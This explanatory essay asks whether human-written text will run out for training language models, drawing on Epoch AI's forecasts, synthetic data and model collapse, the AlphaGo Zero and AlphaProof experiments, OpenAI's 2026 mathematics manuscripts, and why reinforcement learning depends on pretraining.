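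### When demand would reach the limit

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave them equal weight. One continued the trend from 2010 to 2024, when training sets grew 2.4-fold a year across about 80 published language models.

The other projection started from computing power, since chips and electricity limit how much text a developer can process. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per token for each of the model's weights. For a fixed budget of operations, performance is best at about 20 tokens per weight. If $C$ is the budget, $D$ the number of tokens and $N$ the number of weights, then $C = 6ND$ and $N = D/20$, so

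$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training budget of $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP requires about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock of human text. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach that budget in 2028, the median year in their forecast for the text to run out.

Developers often use more text than this formula recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per weight, which is over ten times the recommended ratio. The forecast date became earlier with higher ratios, moving to 2027 at five times the recommended ratio and 2025 at a hundred times.

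A simpler calculation shows how much the date depends on each assumption. It starts from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. If the largest training sets grow by a factor $g$ every year, they reach a stock of $S$ trillion tokens after $\ln(S/15)/\ln g$ years:

| Growth per year | Years to 100 trillion | Years to 300 trillion | Years to 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
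| 2.7-fold | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 3.7-fold | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The 2.7-fold rate is from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), and the 3.7-fold rate is from its page on dataset sizes. At the 2.7-fold rate, the largest training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in spring 2027. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens rather than 100 trillion would delay the date by only a little over two years. New writing would delay the spring 2027 date by less than three months if the web grows about 7% a year, the figure Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (2024).

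Epoch has moved its date before. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality language data would run out before 2026. It estimated the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that books, papers and similar curated sources made up half of it. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, and that models could train on the same text several times. Llama 3 alone used more tokens than the whole 2022 estimate. The date moved because people found a use for text that Epoch had excluded, and this could happen again.

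### How much developers have used

The largest training sets of early 2025 on Epoch AI's list are those of Llama 4, with 30 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 36 trillion. Qwen3 appeared a year after Llama 3 and used 2.4 times as much data, exactly matching the old trend. Its 36 trillion tokens are about an eighth of the 300 trillion, or about a third of the distinct text. The list also gives 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model of August 2025, but I would not rely on that figure because it is hard to reconcile with the 23 trillion listed for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day.

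The scenario with the heaviest overtraining, in which the text ran out in 2025, did not visibly come true, but less information is now public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training set sizes of several of their largest models.

Computing power is easier to estimate from outside. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. The formula above gives 41 trillion tokens for that budget. Epoch estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. This again puts the date at 2028, as long as developers keep dividing their budgets between weights and text as before. They may not, since more of the budget is going to reinforcement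 learning, which generates most of its own data.

In *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI argues that human text might run out before 2030 but data in general will not. Epoch expects images, video or synthetic data to make up for the shortage if at least one of them proves useful enough.

### Getting more from the same text

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which summarises 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text for the models and data they studied. The gains from further passes fell quickly.

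A curve that levels off at 15, the top of the range above, gives an idea of the shape. If $k$ is the number of passes, let the dataset be worth

$$1+14\left(1-e^{-(k-1)/14}\right)$$

times its size in fresh text. Four passes are then worth 3.7 fresh copies, so the reader loses very little by repeating. Forty passes are worth only about 14, for ten times the computing cost of four. The curve is an illustration and not Muennighoff's fitted law, but any curve with a ceiling has the same consequence: repetition extends the supply once, and then it stops helping.

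Better training methods might extend it further. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They worked with 200 million tokens. A large model that goes over so little text many times normally starts to memorise it and gets worse on anything new. Kim and colleagues used strong regularisation, a set of penalties that discourage memorising, and found that the loss then kept falling as the model grew:

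$$L(N)=L_\infty+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that an infinitely large model would approach. They compared training recipes by this limit. Training several models separately and combining their predictions (an ensemble) lowered the limit further. Their best recipe needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline to reach the same limit. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so they also trained a single model, an eighth of the size, to imitate it. This smaller model kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. With mathematical text, their methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as ordinary continued pretraining.

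These are large gains, but Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used. They predict that the gains will persist with larger datasets, though this is an extrapolation. Even if the gains persisted in full, a 5.17-fold reduction in the text needed would offset only about 20 months of growth in demand, at 2.7-fold a year.

Data efficiency would have to keep improving to solve the problem. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold every year. If all of that reduction came from learning more per token, it would almost keep pace with demand, but nobody knows what share does. *Explorative Modeling*, a paper from July 2026, reports a 6.2-fold gain in sample efficiency from a method in which a model produces several candidates and trains on the one that best matches the data. The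 experiments covered images, video and language, and the abstract does not specify which of them the gain applies to.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* goes further and argues that AI systems doing AI research could invent an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Such an algorithm would make the stock of text almost irrelevant. But this argument depends on AI systems becoming superhuman at AI research before the shortage holds them back, which is a large part of what the supply argument calls into question.

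### Synthetic text and model collapse

Language models can also write training text to make up for a shortage of human text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Models can therefore produce enough text, but a model trained on it may learn little or get worse.

The second possibility is model collapse. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose information about the original human data, and their output becomes more uniform and less realistic. Results from several groups, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), suggest that mixing human and synthetic data reduces the problem.

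A small calculation shows why keeping the human data matters. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people, in a population where heights typically differ from the average by 10 centimetres. Her estimate of the average will typically be off by 1 centimetre. A program then generates 100 heights around her estimate, with the same spread, and someone estimates the average again from those heights alone. If this process repeats, each new estimate adds another error of the same size, so the expected squared error of the $k$th estimate is $k$ square centimetres. The tenth estimate is typically off by 3.2 centimetres.

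Now suppose that everyone keeps the original measurements and all the invented ones, and averages the lot. In round $k$ the new batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data, so its error counts for only $1/k^2$:

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

The typical error stays between the original 1 centimetre and 1.3 centimetres, however many rounds follow. It never falls below 1 centimetre because the invented heights contain no information about real people. Avoiding collapse therefore falls well short of replacing the missing data.

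The evidence on language models looks similar. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training, sometimes five to ten times, but the finished models are no better than those trained on real text alone. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task.

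Some synthetic text is rewritten human text. A model might turn a rambling forum thread about a broken boiler into a clear question and answer. This can make the thread easier to learn from, but the diagnosis still comes from the person who worked it out. A program that checks a model's answers, however, adds information that the model did not have. If a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and a program keeps the twelve that are correct, the model can learn from those twelve. This is consistent with the AI Index, which reports better results for synthetic data in the training that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning.

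Machine-written text also makes human text harder to find. The AI Index cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI generated about 52% of newly published online articles by early 2025. Developers still have their archives of older pages, so the web as a whole is more like the second height example than the first, but recent human writing is a shrinking share of what a new crawl collects.

### Private text, other media and paid writers

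Public web pages contain only part of the text people produce. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each contain on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. The text is also probably of lower quality, and it belongs to competing companies.

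According to the 2024 estimate, images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and video to 1,350 trillion, which is too little to prevent a bottleneck. Yet *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more. The disagreement is partly about how to convert images and video into tokens. The 2024 estimate counts one second of video as about 30 tokens, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a second of video teaches a language model, and a year of footage from a car park might teach it less than a page of text.

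Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues considered this uneconomical for general pretraining. It makes more sense for specialist material, where a small amount can matter a great deal. Licensing existing text is cheaper, and in May 2025 the New York Times agreed to let Amazon train on its articles.

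### Peak data and the pace of progress

In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared training data to fossil fuel and said the world had reached "peak data". Elon Musk has claimed that AI had exhausted all human data for training. OpenMined cites both remarks in *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, but rejects this way of describing the problem and points out that developers built almost all of these AI models from the public web.

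The comparison with fuel is accurate in that demand has grown far faster than new writing. It is misleading because training a model on a page doesn't destroy the page, whereas burning oil destroys the oil. The benefit of further passes over the same text runs out with the methods available, but a better method may get more out of it.

Sutton repeated the supply claim at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Jin Yezi (2026), reporting for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, quotes him as saying that the current method has reached its limit, that many high-quality sources are used up, and that this approach cannot generate new knowledge. The last point is the ceiling argument. Jin gives no figure for the remaining supply.

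Sutton's claim and Epoch's forecast could both be right, because Epoch counts all text that passes a general quality filter, whether or not it can still improve a strong model. There may be 60 trillion tokens of decent prose that no large training run has used, with very little in them that would help a model prove a theorem. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this text would help, which would require testing each kind on an already strong model.

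Overall progress shows no sign of having slowed for lack of text. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. The leading score was about 142 in December 2024 and about 150 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166. The leading score therefore rose by about 1 point a month in the first period and about 1.2 points a month in the second.

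But Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was slowing, and the index can't show whether that is true. A score of 166 reflects pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while answering, so gains from the last two could hide a slowdown in gains from pretraining. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train two models on different amounts of human text, give both the same reinforcement learning, and compare the results. Most of the companies with enough computing power to do this at full scale have stopped publishing the size of their training sets.

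## Go and mathematics with fewer human examples

Researchers have come close to comparing Go programs that learned from different amounts of human data, a comparison that is missing for language models. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built a series of Go programs, the last of which learned without any human games.

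AlphaGo, the earliest of these programs, started with a neural network trained to predict the moves of human experts, much as pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token. The network then improved through reinforcement learning, in games against itself. In March 2016 a version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. So starting from human games did not limit the program to human level once it also learned from self-play.

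Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It started with random moves and never saw a human game. They rated it against its predecessors in a tournament that allowed five seconds a move, on a scale where a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four:

| Program | Human games in training | Rating | Best-known result |
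|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

### The 100–0 match and a fairer comparison

The best-known result comes from an earlier and shorter training run, in which AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, after 36 hours. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the same conditions as the Seoul match against Lee Sedol and won all 100 games.

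That score is weaker evidence about human data than it looks, because the programs also differed in design. AlphaGo Zero had a newer type of neural network, and it used one network both to suggest moves and to judge positions, while AlphaGo Lee had a separate network for each job. Silver and colleagues measured these changes by training four networks on the same games, and found that each change was worth roughly 600 rating points. A player with a 1,200-point lead should win 999 games in a thousand, so the better design could account for most of the 100–0 score even without self-play.

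They also ran a fairer test, in which they trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. Shown positions from professional games, this network picked the professional's actual move 54.3% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's network, after its three days of self-play, did so 49.0% of the time. But AlphaGo Zero had beaten the human-trained player within its first day of training. It was worse at predicting people and much better at winning. (The paper's text adds that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games. The error figures in its appendix show the reverse, 0.207 for the human-trained network against 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero's.)

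This is good evidence for the ceiling argument, since the two networks differed mainly in what they learned from. It is not conclusive, because the human games came from amateurs and were fixed in number, whereas AlphaGo Zero could always play another game. The experiment did not test how strong the imitator would have become with a hundred times as many games, or with only professional games. The paper accordingly states only that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. Google DeepMind (2017) was bolder in its announcement, describing the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

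AlphaGo Master is a test of whether starting from human games does lasting harm when self-play follows. It had the same network design, search and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games. It lost to Zero by 89 games to 11. The human start may have weakened it, but so may the hand-designed features it also kept. Even so, Master had already won all 60 of its games against the best human players.

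AlphaGo Zero discovered much of what people know about Go by itself. It found corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

### How AlphaGo Zero decided what to try

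AlphaGo Zero could find such moves because its designers had built exploration into the way it searched. Before each move in self-play the program ran 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network then estimates which player is winning there. At every step along the way, the search picks the move with the highest value of

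$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

$Q$ is the average estimate from all simulations that went through this move. $P$ is the probability the network assigned to the move before the search began. $N$ is the number of earlier visits to the move, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 90 visits. It scores

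$$0.50 + 0.6\times\frac{10}{91}\approx 0.57$$

Move B has a lower average, 0.45, and a lower probability, 0.3, but only 10 visits. It scores

$$0.45 + 0.3\times\frac{10}{11}\approx 0.72$$

The next simulation therefore tries B, although A has looked better so far. If B's average stays at 0.45, the search chooses B for 16 simulations in a row, until B's bonus has shrunk enough that A scores higher. If B is stronger than it looked, its average rises and the search stays with it longer.

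The bonus is proportional to $P$, so a move to which the network gives a very low probability would get almost no visits. To prevent this, during self-play the program mixes random noise into the probabilities for its next move, with a weight of one quarter. If a move has a probability of 0.001 and the noise happens to give it 0.2, the search uses 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.05, which is some fifty times the original probability. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program also picks randomly among the moves it has searched, in proportion to their visits, so that its games do not all open the same way.

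Training then moves the network towards the conclusions of the search. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

where $v$ is the result that the network predicted, $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the probability that the search gave it. The second part is the pretraining loss with a different target, the program's own search instead of a person's choice. If the network gives a move 10% and the search, after looking ahead, gives it 60%, training raises the 10%. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better targets. Silver and Sutton have this kind of loop in mind when they ask for data that improves with the agent.

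Searching ahead also remained important after training. When Silver and colleagues turned off the search and had the 40-day network always play the move it gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's and more than 2,000 points below the complete program's.

AlphaGo Zero's search explores in the full sense, since it picks some moves for the information they bring, but it less closely resembles curiosity. It uses the number of earlier visits to a move as a crude measure of what the program does not know, so a move with 90 visits gets a small bonus even if its value is still in doubt. Schmidhuber's formula would instead reward the program for improving its predictions. AlphaGo Zero was rewarded only for winning, and its engineers fixed the rule for exploring before the first game.

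### What Go provides for free

A program could learn Go without human examples because the game has exact rules and always produces a winner. AlphaGo Zero had the rules from the start, including the legal moves in every position, so it could work out exactly what would follow any move, any number of times. A person who played one game an hour, day and night, would need about 560 years to play 4.9 million games. Even a game between two players who move at random has a winner, which gives them a result to learn from.

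DeepMind generalised the method as AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go with one generic algorithm. This shows that the method did not depend on some peculiarity of Go. But all three games have exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear result, so AlphaZero's success does not show whether the method would work without them.

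Mathematics has some of these features. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write statements and proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step against exact rules. But random steps rarely lead to a proof. Suppose a proof needs ten correct steps and there are 100 options at each. A program that picks at random will complete the proof about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, so it will almost never have a success to learn from. If the program already gives each correct step a probability of one half, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A theorem-proving program therefore has much more to gain than a Go program from starting from human examples.

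### AlphaProof

AlphaProof still started from human text. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model joined to AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The model proposes proof steps, a search tests them in Lean, and the model trains on every proof that Lean accepts, which lets it attempt harder problems.

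AlphaProof needed many practice problems, and few existed in Lean. Its developers collected about a million problems in ordinary mathematical language and trained another model, a version of Gemini, to translate them into Lean. Such a translator makes mistakes. It might drop the word "positive" from a problem about positive whole numbers, which would change the problem and perhaps make the statement false. These mistakes do little harm in training, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean can check either.

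According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof also learned during the test itself when working on its hardest problems. It generated variants of a problem it couldn't solve, then trained only on these and the original until it found a full proof. For example, if the problem concerned all whole numbers, a variant might concern only the even ones. AlphaProof generated its own exercises at this stage, although people had chosen the original problem.

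The published figures for AlphaProof count different things. Silver and Sutton write that it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more, which makes the human contribution tiny. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* counts formal problems instead. There were 80 million, an average of 80 for each of the million that people had written, so nearly everything AlphaProof practised on goes back to a question that some person had thought worth asking. Go needed no such collection, because the empty board is the only starting position and every later position comes from play.

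At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

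The medal is evidence of skill but not of new knowledge, since olympiad organisers already have the solutions. Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 and, according to Nature Asia's summary, they acknowledge its limits on other kinds of difficult problem. Testing whether a system can go beyond what people know requires questions that nobody has answered.

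### Open problems, from AlphaEvolve to Erdős

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, did so using language models trained on far more human text, with no training on the problem at hand. A person supplies a computer program and a rule for scoring it. The models propose changes, and the system automatically scores each new version and returns the best ones to the models for further changes. The models' weights stay fixed throughout.

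One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers to multiply two four-by-four matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can verify it by writing out the algebra, without having to trust the model. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

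Many later attempts have used the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of questions behind him. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked one of these in 1980. Take a sequence of whole numbers that grows extremely fast, such as 2, 4, 16, 256, where each number is the square of the one before. Multiply each number by the next, and add up the reciprocals of the products:

$$\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{64}+\frac{1}{4096}+\dots$$

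The question was whether such a sum is always irrational, meaning that it cannot be written as a fraction of two whole numbers. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia solved the main case without human help. It was one of four Erdős problems that the company reported solving this way in December 2025. The *LeanMarathon* system later produced a complete 8,513-line formal proof of the result. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) gives further examples, including an open conjecture in algebra that a system called AxiomProver solved and formalised.

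We can't judge how often such systems fail from single successes. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, gives some idea of the failure rate. In a run with a fixed budget, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the set's 68 problems, or about 3%.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a far larger collection, produced by a model it has neither named nor released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, while most other reports describe 372 families of related results. The claims are very ambitious. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers cannot solve quickly even approximately. Another manuscript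 claims that the Riemann zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would extend this to every real part above 1/2.

Most of the results took little effort by the standards of research. OpenAI said each took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing Scientific American, that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt. A few needed more effort. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the zeta result as an exception to the usual procedure, and people edited that manuscript to make it readable.

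All of these figures come from OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the result.

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, is not a success rate, because one family can contain several results and the company may have left out minor solutions. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. The survey researchers who never wrote up their null results left a similar gap in the record.

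It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. This is still a guess, and OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about it. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what AlphaProof left to people, and that would be the most interesting fact about the release for the question of whether models inherit curiosity as well as answers.

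### What outsiders have confirmed

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

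He worries about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which are the majority. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that about a third of the results had a formal proof on the day of release. In late November, Infobae cited OpenAI's repository in reporting that about 42% of the main results had one. Both figures may be right, since OpenAI had promised to add formal proofs as they became available.

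Reports also disagree about whether the findings were endorsed by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release. Engadget wrote that the panel had confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times wrote that the panel had described the collection as containing solutions to hundreds of open questions but had not endorsed the findings. The second account fits better with the withdrawals that followed. The panel's published advice was about conduct. It urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of computing power but not the prompts.

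A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, and anyone with the code can rerun the check. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the sentence in the paper, because Lean doesn't check that they mean the same thing. If a theorem is about every number greater than five but the formal version is only about at least one such number, Lean will accept a proof of the formal version and the theorem will remain unproved.

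OpenAI's most famous claim is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, released on 8 September 2026. The problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is to determine whether the standard equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. A large group of agents spent 88 hours on the solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, though not the one in the paper. OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

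Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Either way, outsiders cannot measure how much of the solution came from recent human work without knowing what the agents had read.

Three further claims followed on 26 October. OpenAI released the model's output for two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns rotating an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, so nobody else can check it.

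Checking proofs has become much easier in the same period. In early September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and by November the company said the same job took 30 hours. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts accepted the September translation and several by the startup Axiom Math, which formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Axiom says it also found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. But a similar project by Meta, covering 26 textbooks, turned out in May to be full of errors. The remaining manuscripts could therefore have formal proofs within months, as long as someone checks that the translations are faithful.

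### Imitation alone, and imitation followed by practice

If even a tenth of OpenAI's results hold up, a system built on human text has proved dozens of theorems that no person had proved. This would not refute the ceiling argument, because Silver and Sutton claim only that imitation "in isolation" is not enough, and none of the systems that have reached new results learned that way. It would refute the stronger claim that no system that starts from human data can get beyond it, but AlphaGo had already disproved that by beating Lee Sedol.

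AlphaEvolve comes closest to a counterexample, because its models did not learn from the search. But it kept only the proposals that scored well when it ran them, and the scores shaped what it tried next. Silver and Sutton's definition of experience is broad enough to include this, which rules out nearly every counterexample to the ceiling argument from mathematics. That breadth also makes the argument less of a prediction, because almost any developer who wants a model to solve open problems will let it check its work.

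The results weaken the supply argument's case for pessimism about text. Text that no longer improves a model through pretraining can still teach it techniques to combine when searching for a proof. AlphaProof gained more from attempting its million problems than it would have from learning to predict their text. None of the mathematical systems has started from the rules alone and reached the level of rivals trained on human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

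OpenAI could measure how much imitation contributed by giving the pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning, the same 4,000 problems and computing power, with a Lean checker to sort the answers. If the model proved a similar number of new theorems, it must already have learned the methods and ideas from human text, and that kind of learning could go much further than Silver and Sutton suppose. If it proved almost none, the result would be the best evidence for their argument since AlphaGo Zero. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on an unreleased model, but they have run smaller versions on problems with known answers to test whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it better at using those it has.

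## Why reinforcement learning on language models depends on pretraining

To make a language model better at mathematics, a developer can have it write several answers to a problem and check each one against the known solution. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, and the process repeats with another problem. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it counts as experience under Silver and Sutton's definition. But training can only reinforce correct answers that the model writes, and at first the model writes them only if pretraining has made them likely enough.

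### The sampling loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a widely used version of the loop called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines how far training raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$. The standard deviation, std, measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the one correct answer earns 1 while the others earn 0. The correct answer's advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26, so a single lucky answer has a large effect. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

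Long solutions make success rare. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7, it completes the solution with probability $0.7^{20}$, or about once in 1,250 attempts. Small changes in that probability matter a great deal:

| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts per correct solution | Groups of 16 with at least one correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27,000 | 0.06% |
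| 0.7 | 1,250 | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 87 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 87% |

On a task that takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that starts with a 0.6 chance of getting each step right learns nothing from nearly all of its attempts. A model that starts at 0.8 soon has enough successes to learn from, and it needs fewer attempts as it improves. A model without pretraining that chose each step at random from 50,000 tokens, only one of them right, would succeed about once in $10^{94}$ attempts.

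### The exploration tax

Jiang (2025), in *The Era of Exploration*, describes pretraining as an upfront "exploration tax". Developers spend vast amounts of computing power on varied text, and in return they get a model whose random samples are often sensible. Jiang uses this idea to explain why small models reason much better after distillation, which means training on solutions written by larger models. He argues that small models struggle to find good solutions by themselves, and distillation lets them inherit the benefits of the larger model's pretraining. Some people take the improvement as evidence that good reasoning doesn't require a large model, but Jiang points out that the small models still need the large model's solutions.

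To show how expensive exploration is without any prior knowledge, Jiang cites a lower bound that Dann and Brunskill published in 2015. Ignoring a constant factor, the number of episodes a learner needs is at least

$$\frac{S\,A\,H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

An episode is one complete attempt at the task. $S$ is the number of situations (states) the learner can be in, $A$ is the number of actions available in each, and $H$ is the number of decisions in an episode. $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner's total reward may fall short of the best possible.

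The greenhouse program has ten temperature bands, a heater that is on or off, and one decision an hour. An episode is a day, so $H$ is 24. By the formula, the program needs $10\times2\times24^2$, or 11,520, days to come within one point a day of the best policy, and that is more than 31 years. For a language model, every possible text so far is a separate state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion texts of two tokens.

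The bound applies to a learner that treats every state as unrelated to the others, as if each had its own row in a table. A neural network can apply what it learns from one text to similar texts, so the bound doesn't prove that reinforcement learning on language must fail without pretraining. It does show that the learner needs a way to identify similar situations, and pretraining is the only one anyone has made work at this scale.

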